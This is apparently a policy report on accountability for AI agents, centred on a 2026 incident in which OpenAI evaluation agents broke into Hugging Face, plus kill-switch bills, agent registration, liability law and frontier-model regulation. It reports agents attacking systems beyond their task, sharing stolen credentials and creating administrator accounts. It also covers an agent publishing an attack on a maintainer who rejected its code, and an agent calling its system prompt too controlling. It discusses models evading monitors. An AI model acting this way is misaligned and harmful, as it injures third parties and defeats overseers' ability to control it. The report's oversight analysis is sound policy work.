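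OpenAI has published the most striking evidence on these safeguards, all of it from its own tests after the incident. In one test, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the evaluation from which the intrusion began. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products.

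OpenAI's blog post and one part of its technical report attribute the drop to ChatGPT's settings, but a later part of the report names the settings of Codex, the company's coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary. The experiments compared these settings with the lighter, generic instructions that OpenAI uses when evaluating research models. Since the test changed the instructions and the software together, it is unclear how much each contributed. This matters because IMDA trusts instructions less than any other kind of control.

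OpenAI also doesn't give the underlying rates for this result. If, hypothetically, half of all agents attacked under the research settings, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.5%, or six agents out of 1,200. Six could be enough, since in July one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate also rests on its own retrospective test of an incident it had already studied. For its review of past runs, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved. If the current monitors include the same changes, the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar failure. OpenAI also reports no false-alarm rate with the estimate, so the monitors may have raised an early alarm only because they raise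 alarms often.

Even so, the tests make it hard to argue that OpenAI lacked the means to do better. It had the production settings in July and already used monitors of this type elsewhere. A sensible rule for cyber evaluations would let developers switch off the filters that distort the result, but not the monitoring.

IMDA warns that the written reasoning these monitors read may not faithfully explain what an agent does, so monitors have to check the agent's actions as well, as OpenAI's now do.

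An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert but let the agents continue. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds. Pausing by default may prove more valuable than a better monitor, because staff no longer have to be certain that something is wrong before they halt a run. However, this is still OpenAI's own policy, and the company can change it.

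### Agent identifiers

Hugging Face could tell from its log that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. Identifiers are meant to provide that information. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity that other systems can verify cryptographically and that is linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The record should show whether the agent was acting for a particular user. An agent should never have more authority than the person who authorised it.

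Existing identity systems are poorly suited to agents because they usually assume one individual with fixed permissions. An agent may serve several people with different rights, or start other agents and pass work to them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST wants to make actions traceable to an agent and then to the human who delegated the authority. It would do this by adapting standards that companies already use, such as OAuth, which lets one service act on a user's behalf at another without the user's password. This should be quicker than inventing a new system, but it leaves the problem of agents that start other agents unsolved.

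Gottheimer told Axios that his bill would help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". An inventory can do this for agents that a company deployed itself, but it helps much less with a stranger's agent, which may carry no identifier or somebody else's. OpenAI's agents used login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, which pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Identifiers would help against intruders only if websites restricted visitors without one, which would make access harder for people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Someone must also keep the record behind each identifier accurate, which is a matter for the firms that run agents and for any law that makes them register.

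### Shutdown and the AI Kill Switch Act

A stop function has to be in place before anyone needs it, but Staufer and colleagues found none documented for some autonomous products. Stopping is also risky, because an agent halted midway may have paid for flights without booking a hotel. The deployer therefore needs a plan for finishing or undoing the work.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require some companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to issue rules. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

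The bill applies to a system only if its training used computing power worth more than $100 million and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, the bill would not cover a newly released model in its first year, though the department could revise the definitions.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so it could stop short of a full shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and could go to a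 federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Penalties reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

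As written, the bill might not have applied to the breach that brought it attention. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The intrusion began in a test, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage. The testing exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, but the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it fits the breach poorly. Congress could fix this by covering internal models and ending the exclusion as soon as an agent acts on an outsider's systems.

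### Models that resist or have been copied

In Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, Lieu supports the bill by arguing that powerful AI systems can "even resist human intervention". But if a model can resist, or if copies of it are running elsewhere, a law requiring an off switch may achieve nothing.

Resistance is the more manageable difficulty, because a model runs on computers that people can turn off or disconnect without its cooperation. It becomes a serious problem if an agent gains control of those computers or of the tools for stopping it. OpenAI's agents came close to this on 19 July, when they obtained administrator access to a group of the company's servers. OpenAI could still end the evaluation runs, but its staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuild the affected systems. A shutdown control should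 therefore be out of the agent's reach, and the company should rehearse using it. The bill provides for an inspection after a company confirms that it has obeyed an order, but it does not mention rehearsals.

Copies are harder to shut down, even inside one company. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down. On 29 July they found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. Finding that version took ten days from the first alert, although the company wanted to stop the models and controlled the machines. An up-to-date list of every running copy would make a shutdown duty far more useful, and the bill's rules could require one.

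An order to the developer cannot stop a copy of a model that is running on someone else's computers, whether the copy was stolen or the developer allowed people to download it. The objection is right about those cases, and the remedy has to come earlier, by preventing an agent from copying its own model out of the company. The bill counts a model's unauthorised access to its own parameters as a loss of control, but it would give the company 15 days after becoming aware of the access to file a report, while the whole intrusion at Hugging Face lasted three days.

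## What can be required of the people and firms that run agents?

Ordering a developer to stop an agent does not work if the agent is running on somebody else's computer, but the person who started it can usually stop it. This is a practical reason to hold users and deployers accountable for what their agents do. They also choose which task to delegate, which accounts to connect and how closely to watch the agent, and no developer can make those choices for them. In the Lisbon example, the travel agency decided to offer its customers an assistant that could spend their money.

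Accountability gives users and deployers a reason to choose carefully. If a firm could escape responsibility by showing that its agent had acted alone, it would have a legal incentive to supervise less. California has barred that defence by statute. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

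The law can also impose duties before anything goes wrong. Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. However, Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk.

### How the law treats a human agent

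The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others, so it is an obvious source of rules. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes a definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law. Under this definition, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

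Suppose the travel agency employs a human clerk and tells her to book rooms costing up to 200 euros a night. She has actual authority to do so, and the travel agency must pay for any room she books within the limit. If the travel agency has privately forbidden her to promise refunds and she promises one anyway, it may still have to honour the promise, because it put her behind its counter and a customer could reasonably assume that clerks there can promise refunds. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It depends on what the principal has led the customer to believe, so a secret instruction does not remove it.

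The principal can also be liable for wrongs that its agent commits at work. A travel agency, for example, can be liable if its clerk carelessly sends a customer's passport details to a stranger. The clerk in turn owes the travel agency a duty of loyalty, which forbids her from picking a hotel because its owner pays her a private commission.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) stresses that agency law concerns three parties: the principal, the agent and the third party who deals with the agent. The protection of third parties is the most useful part for AI agents. A customer can hold a travel agency to a promise its agent made without knowing what instructions the agency gave the agent.

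### Where the analogy fails

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, but does not suggest that courts could simply apply it to them, because software cannot consent, own property or appear in court. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which tactics are acceptable, when the agent should report back and whether it may pass work to other agents. A human employee would fill these gaps with some knowledge of the employer, the law and what gets people fired.

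Principals usually manage such gaps through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three may fail with AI agents. An incentive such as a sales commission doesn't motivate a model, which has no income to gain or lose. Monitoring is difficult when an agent acts faster than people can follow and for reasons they cannot interpret. Enforcement fails because nobody can collect damages from software.

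A human agent who exceeds her authority is often personally liable to the third party she dealt with. An AI agent cannot be liable, so if the law released the principal whenever the agent exceeded its instructions, the third party would have no one to claim from, except perhaps the companies that made the agent. Kolt proposes dividing liability among those who design, operate and use agents, and making agents' operations more visible.

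Eliza Mik, who reviewed a draft of Kolt's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, doubts that the vocabulary fits at all. Apparent disloyalty, Mik argues, may come from a badly defined objective, a sloppy prompt or bad programming. Mik regards AI agents as software, which has always done things its users did not intend, and objects that Kolt never explains when a tool becomes an actor. Mik concludes that users must understand the risks, and asks whether people who give their payment details to such an unpredictable technology deserve protection.

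Mik is right that a program cannot be loyal, but the companies behind it can have conflicts of interest. The Lisbon assistant might favour hotels that pay the travel agency a commission, and the traveller would have no way of knowing. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), no rule requires developers and deployers to disclose such conflicts. The brief proposes placing a duty of loyalty on the companies, rather than their software, when their agents serve consumers, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. This would keep a useful part of agency law.

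### Four UK regulators apply existing law

Regulators can act without deciding whether an AI agent is like a clerk. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement on personal AI agents. They are Ofcom, which regulates communications, the Information Commission's Office, which enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them.

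Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) sums up the message that the law still applies to AI agents, and particularly to the firms that offer them to consumers. An agent's autonomy therefore does not relieve those firms of responsibility. The CMA had taken a similar view in research that accompanied its guidance for deployers on 9 March. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, quotes the CMA as saying that greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility".

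One agent can concern several regulators. Lewis Silkin repeats an example from an earlier DRCF paper of a retail assistant that raises issues for all four DRCF regulators. Their remits suggest that the travel agency should be able to answer some questions before it launches the Lisbon assistant. Does the assistant show customers the full price and terms before committing them? Who receives their passport details? Who authorised each payment, and what happens if a customer disputes one? The travel agency may need the agent builder's help to answer these questions.

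In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) members set out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market. Some firms had approached them early, but Loosemore quotes the members' complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". A week later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

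Applying existing law is quick because Parliament does not have to pass anything. It works before launch only if firms talk to regulators in time, and the letter suggests that some do not. It is also much easier to apply to businesses than to someone who runs an agent at home.

### What the terms of service say

Contracts already make users responsible, often in blunter language than regulators use. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Two researchers read the documents independently, sorted their clauses into ownership, liability, data use and delegation, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

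The providers generally let users own the tool's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, customers use the service "solely at your own risk", and the company's total liability cannot exceed $100 or the amount the customer has paid, whichever is greater. For a new subscriber, that cap could be less than the price of a few plane tickets an agent bought by mistake. Cursor, JetBrains and Replit require users to cover the company's losses from certain claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored its safety features.

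Treude mainly criticizes the documents for treating delegation to an agent as just another way of using a tool. They make the user responsible however much the agent did alone. That was reasonable when a programmer read each suggestion before accepting it, but it is less reasonable when an agent plans and makes a long series of changes. The study covers only coding tools and does not consider which clauses a court would enforce. Contracts bind only those who agree to them, so these clauses would not stop the guesthouse owner in the Lisbon example from bringing a claim.

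If users must check an agent's work, some record should show whether they did. Farrag and Saber looked for one in 121 items: the documentation of four coding agents, the controls on the platforms where the agents work, and the terms of seven providers. They found no record that would show a user had done the check that the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, shows that somebody submitted a review but not the outcome.

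Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that does the evaluation itself and records an approval. A user could be answerable for a check that the provider's own software made. This finding is firmer than the study's findings that records are missing, because it rests on text present in both sets of documents. Other readers tested eight of the study's claims that something was absent and refuted five.

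### People who build their own agents

Some users choose most of the settings themselves. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, nine of whom described their agents as romantic partners. The companions were general-purpose models with added features such as lasting memory, scheduled wake-ups and tools. Six of the women had no programming experience when they began. In a separate study, Feng and colleagues inspected the code of twelve open-source companion and assistant projects but did not run it.

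Similar limits were firm in one project's code and weak in another's. One assistant's software holds back notifications during quiet hours, whatever the model produces. Another project only instructs the model, in its prompt, not to repeat offers the user has declined. A third sends the model's output to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for doing nothing. A user cannot discover these differences by talking to the agent.

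The women understood the mechanisms they had set up, but some gave their agents more freedom because they saw them as partners. One deleted much of her agent's system prompt, its standing instructions, after the agent described the prompt as too controlling. Another worked hard to connect an e-mail tool so that her agent could write to pen pals without her having to see the letters. She wanted the agent to have a life of its own, but nobody would then check what it sent to other people.

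Other participants kept tighter control, sometimes only after a failure. One required the agent to ask before spending money. Another restricted her agent to reading files after it had modified some on her computer and disrupted its messaging connection. A third asked her agent to delete and revise a forum post that had revealed her occupation. The study drew its ten volunteers from one social media platform, so it cannot show how common any of this is, but it does show that a person can understand how an agent works and still choose not to supervise it closely.

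### An agent with an anonymous operator

OpenClaw has made such agents much easier to run. Mavračić's *Governing AI that actually listens* describes it as an open-source framework that became hugely popular in early 2026. It runs around the clock on the user's hardware and can monitor inboxes, book travel and execute commands. No central provider can see what all these agents are doing.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. By his account, the agent then published a blog post attacking him. He had no contract with anyone behind the agent and could not tell who ran it. The operator later came forward anonymously.

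The case for holding the operator accountable is strong here. The operator set the agent to work on other people's projects, gave it the means to publish and did not supervise it closely enough to stop the post. But a victim has to find the operator first. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the developer may have billing records that identify the customer, though an outsider would probably need a court order to see them. There are no such records if the model runs on the operator's own machine.

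Mavračić proposes giving every agent a set of executable rules that allow an action, block it or refer it to a person. Such rules might have stopped the post if the operator had installed them, but they would not have helped Shambaugh find out whom to contact.

### Registering agents

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a system for registering and identifying AI agents, partly modelled on company law. A company has to register before it can do business, and its entry gives outsiders a name and address for complaints and lawsuits. An agent's registration would likewise identify a person or company accountable for it.

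Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their design ties each registered agent to at least one person or company. While the agent works, software checks its actions against machine-readable legal terms, and revoking those terms ends the agent's authority. They list empirical validation as an open question.

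Registration, like an identifier, would have helped Shambaugh only if the site that hosts Matplotlib's code had required it. To enforce that rule, the site would have to tell agents from people, which is difficult when an agent can use a web browser much as a person does.

Whoever runs a registry must also decide what counts as one agent. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident were separate runs of two models, and registering every run would be impractical. The law firm Baker Botts cites a forecast that "non-human and agentic identities", a category wider than AI agents, will exceed 45 billion by the end of 2026. Registering the operator and each lasting deployment would be more manageable, and victims could still find out whom to contact.

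As with agent identifiers, the drawback is a loss of anonymity. A registry could limit that loss by working like vehicle registration. Outsiders would see only a number, and the registry would release the owner's name to people with a legitimate claim, which would have included Shambaugh.

### Are users to blame for what they cannot see?

Critics of user accountability say it punishes people for others' decisions. A user does not train the model, often cannot inspect the agent's settings and cannot establish why it acted as it did. Farrag and Saber borrow the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over. Defenders reply that only users set the permissions. Whether they are right depends on who runs the agent.

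| Who runs the agent | What they decide | What they cannot see or change | What the law could fairly require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller using the Lisbon assistant | Destination, dates and budget | Tools, permissions, standing instructions and the model | Honest instructions and attention to clear warnings |
| Travel agency | Whether to offer the assistant, its spending limit and who supervises it | Much of the builder's software and the model's training | Tests before launch, named supervisors and a way to complain |
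| Someone running OpenClaw at home | Task, accounts, permissions and supervision | The model's training and hidden faults in add-ons | Narrow permissions, review of posts about other people, and registration |

The reply fails in the traveller's case because the agent builder decided which actions the assistant could take without asking, and the traveller could not make it check hotels before paying for flights.

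The reply is much stronger against the OpenClaw operator, who could have required approval before the agent published anything. It still has limits, because a beginner may not recognise a malicious add-on, and Mavračić notes that some have appeared in OpenClaw's public marketplace. But beginners have reason to give their agents few permissions at first. The woman who restricted her agent to reading files after it had changed some could have done so from the start.

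Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is whether a deployer could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen. Published incidents have shown that agents can exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions, so a deployer can no longer claim that such harm was unforeseeable. After the events of 2026, this argument is persuasive when applied to a company, but less so when applied to a consumer whose supplier had advertised the agent as safe.

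Responsibility for an agent should therefore rest with whoever can set and enforce its limits. Feng and colleagues tie accountability partly to whether users can inspect, revise and enforce an agent's settings. A provider that wants users to answer for an agent should first give them those controls. Terms of service that hold the user responsible in every case apply even when the user lacks them. Contract terms can also protect suppliers from claims by the firms they supply. If the travel agency compensates the guesthouse owner, a liability cap in its contract with the agent builder may prevent it from recovering the money, even if the builder caused the fault.

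Reed and colleagues propose keeping the deployer primarily responsible, but this would be fair only if the law limited such caps and gave suppliers duties of their own. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (December 2026) still found essential gaps in legal liability for agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

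## What duties does the law place on developers?

The gaps Rossini found concern who pays after an agent causes harm. Developers also have legal duties that apply before any harm occurs, most of them less than two years old. These duties mainly target rare disasters such as a large cyberattack, so they do little for the traveller whose trip to Lisbon went over budget. They still matter for agents because almost all agents run on a few companies' models, and a model's developer has more influence than anyone else over how it behaves.

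### Promises that became law

Laws on the most capable models, often called frontier models, combine five duties. The developer must assess what serious harm its model could do. It must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it measures these risks and what it will do about them. It must test the model before release. It must protect the model's parameters, or weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It must also monitor the model after release, because users connect models to new tools and find uses that earlier tests did not cover.

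Most of these duties began as voluntary practice. METR first proposed the "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and several companies adopted versions of it. Legislators then made such promises compulsory but left most of their content to the companies. For example, a law may require a developer to set danger thresholds without specifying what they should be. This approach lets the rules keep up with a technology that changes faster than statutes, and it uses the developer's knowledge of its own models, but it also allows a developer with lenient thresholds to comply fully.

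### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has promised, or is required, to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both Californian and EU rules, uses thresholds for several kinds of risk, of which cyber offence is the most relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI first divides the ability into three tiers. A tier 1 model gives an attacker little more than public sources do, or some technical help with known methods. A tier 2 model removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only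 a general goal.

Before release, OpenAI runs evaluations that indirectly measure these abilities. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the next tier. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score does not prove it, so OpenAI looks for further evidence, such as tests by human experts and outside evaluators. It treats a model's results in one round of testing as a minimum, because better tools or instructions may later bring out more ability. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it has sometimes acted as if the model had.

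OpenAI then estimates how much risk remains with its safeguards in place. If the risk is too high, it does not release the model until it has added further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records its reasons and the circumstances in which they would no longer hold. It may then approve the model for release or for further development and internal use. Every six months it considers whether its report on its most capable models needs updating, and it may run lighter tests in between.

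The threshold thus informs a judgement but does not trigger an automatic stop. The framework does not give the scores that separate the tiers or a figure for acceptable risk, so two careful teams could reach opposite decisions from the same results, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken the rules. For loss of control, the risk closest to what happened in July, OpenAI calls most of its tiers exploratory.

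The framework also has limited reach inside the company. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models in internal use, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. Its security measures include running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections, a kind of measure that failed in July.

### The EU, California and New York

Two major laws of this type are in force, and a third takes effect on 1 January 2027.

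| Law | Whom it covers | What they owe | Highest penalty | Does it mention agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Documentation; for systemic-risk models, also evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not as a category of their own |
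| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published framework that they follow, a report with each release, and summaries of internal risk for the state | $1 million per violation | No, but it covers harmful acts by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same large developers as in California | Much the same, with oversight by a new state office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No, but it also covers autonomous harmful conduct |

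The EU defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform many different tasks. Its provider must keep technical documentation and tell firms that build on the model what they need to know about its abilities and limits. The second duty is the most useful to the agent builder in the Lisbon example, who has to decide how far to trust the model with a payment card.

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. *Article 55* requires these providers to test their models as an attacker or misuser would, and to assess and reduce risks from the models' development, release or use. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commission statement that lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks.

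The Act is short on detail, so the EU has added a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined when it came out in 2025. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. On paper, they must stop developing, releasing or using a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

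The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press reported. The Commission's AI Office does this work.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, notes that agents match neither of the Act's main categories, the general-purpose model and the high-risk system, and that much of their risk depends on how people deploy them. The developer of the Lisbon assistant's model must assess what the model could do in general, but nobody has a specific duty under these rules to assess what happens when it has access to a payment card and a travel agency's customer list.

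California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from certain causes, such as a model evading its developer's or user's control. According to DLA Piper (2025), large developers must have a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents and the company's internal governance. They must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days, though the law does not define "material".

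SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so California's attorney general can enforce a company's promises. This also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. If a framework commits a company to "appropriate" safeguards, the attorney general would have to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate, and the law sets no standard for judging them.

SB 53's penalty is small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For a developer with annual sales of $20 billion, the highest EU fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. SB 53 therefore depends more on publicity than on fines. Its coverage is also narrow. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that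 smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to that law. One difference is that New York's act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services whose main job is to oversee these developers.

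### Models that never reach the market

Many of these duties begin with a release, which OpenAI never planned for the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

SB 53 covers such models better than the text of the EU Act does. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. But legislators removed assessments of this risk from the public disclosure rules. Developers instead send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. State officials might learn from a summary that a company was testing a dangerous model, but a firm like Hugging Face could not.

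The threshold for catastrophe also makes a violation harder to prove. Stolen credentials and four copied code repositories fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That does not settle whether OpenAI met its duties, since the law also covers the risk of a disaster.

In the EU, a developer that never releases a general-purpose AI model can argue that it has no duties for it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, explains how three definitions support this argument. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.

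Huxiu contrasts this with American state law. California's threshold includes the computing power used to retrain a model, and under an Illinois law, development as well as deployment triggers regulation. In both states, though, the main disclosure duties begin at deployment.

### Does the research exemption cover the July tests?

Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, part of the introductory text that guides the Act's interpretation, excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes product research, testing and development until the product goes on the market or into service.

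Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the interviews, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

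The comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of current law. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". An agent that breaks into a server has affected the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone.

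Seven months before the break-in, Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set out better arguments for covering internal models. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. On this reading, the Act covers a system once the developer starts using it internally. The testing exclusion applies only to the period before internal use begins, and the research exclusion applies only to systems built and used solely for scientific research.

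OpenAI could point out that the wording about a company's own use refers to AI systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to models. It could also argue that its use took place outside the EU, or that the model was used only for research. Pistillo regards the question as open.

Under the Commission's 2024 guidance, a model counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The guidance makes an exception for purely internal processes, but only if the model is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and poses no systemic risk. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally does not apply to models in internal use, but it lists only the first two conditions and omits the third, which is decisive for the models at issue here. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*,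 warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope, and considers the question especially important where AI systems help to create their successors.

The Commission may not need to win this argument. OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July break-in, and some of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents were products too. If those models were on the EU market at the time, their developers already had to assess the risks of developing and using them. The Commission could then ask whether the developers had assessed the risk of running released models without the usual safeguards. This case would be narrower and probably easier, but it would leave out the most dangerous model.

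### The Commission's planned investigations

On 29 August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information under the new powers. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

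By mid-October, the AI Office had also decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient. It had sent both companies requests asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 October, the European Commission had called its scientific advisers to a special meeting on loss of control and related developments.

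Formal investigations may follow in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing them. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies and has not found that either company broke the law.

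In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also want the EU to develop the means to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Such checks may matter more than the size of any fine, since the AI Office learned about both summer incidents from disclosures that the companies chose to make.

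### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has passed no comparable law, but federal agencies can still use their general powers. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Proposals for new rules range from voluntary tests to compulsory audits.

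The White House chose to make testing of AI models voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order, signed in June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The resulting framework gives the government a 30-day preview of new frontier models, The Next Web reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

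The administration has not published the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that companies, researchers and allied governments outside the process will have to guess how it works. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the process includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on which models are covered and what happens after a bad result. Without seeing those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its side of the arrangement. A preview before release would also miss models kept for internal use.

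### Audits in exchange for limits on state law

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act goes much further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it in June with four other House members. In *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Mollenkamp describes the draft as a bargain between federal duties and state powers.

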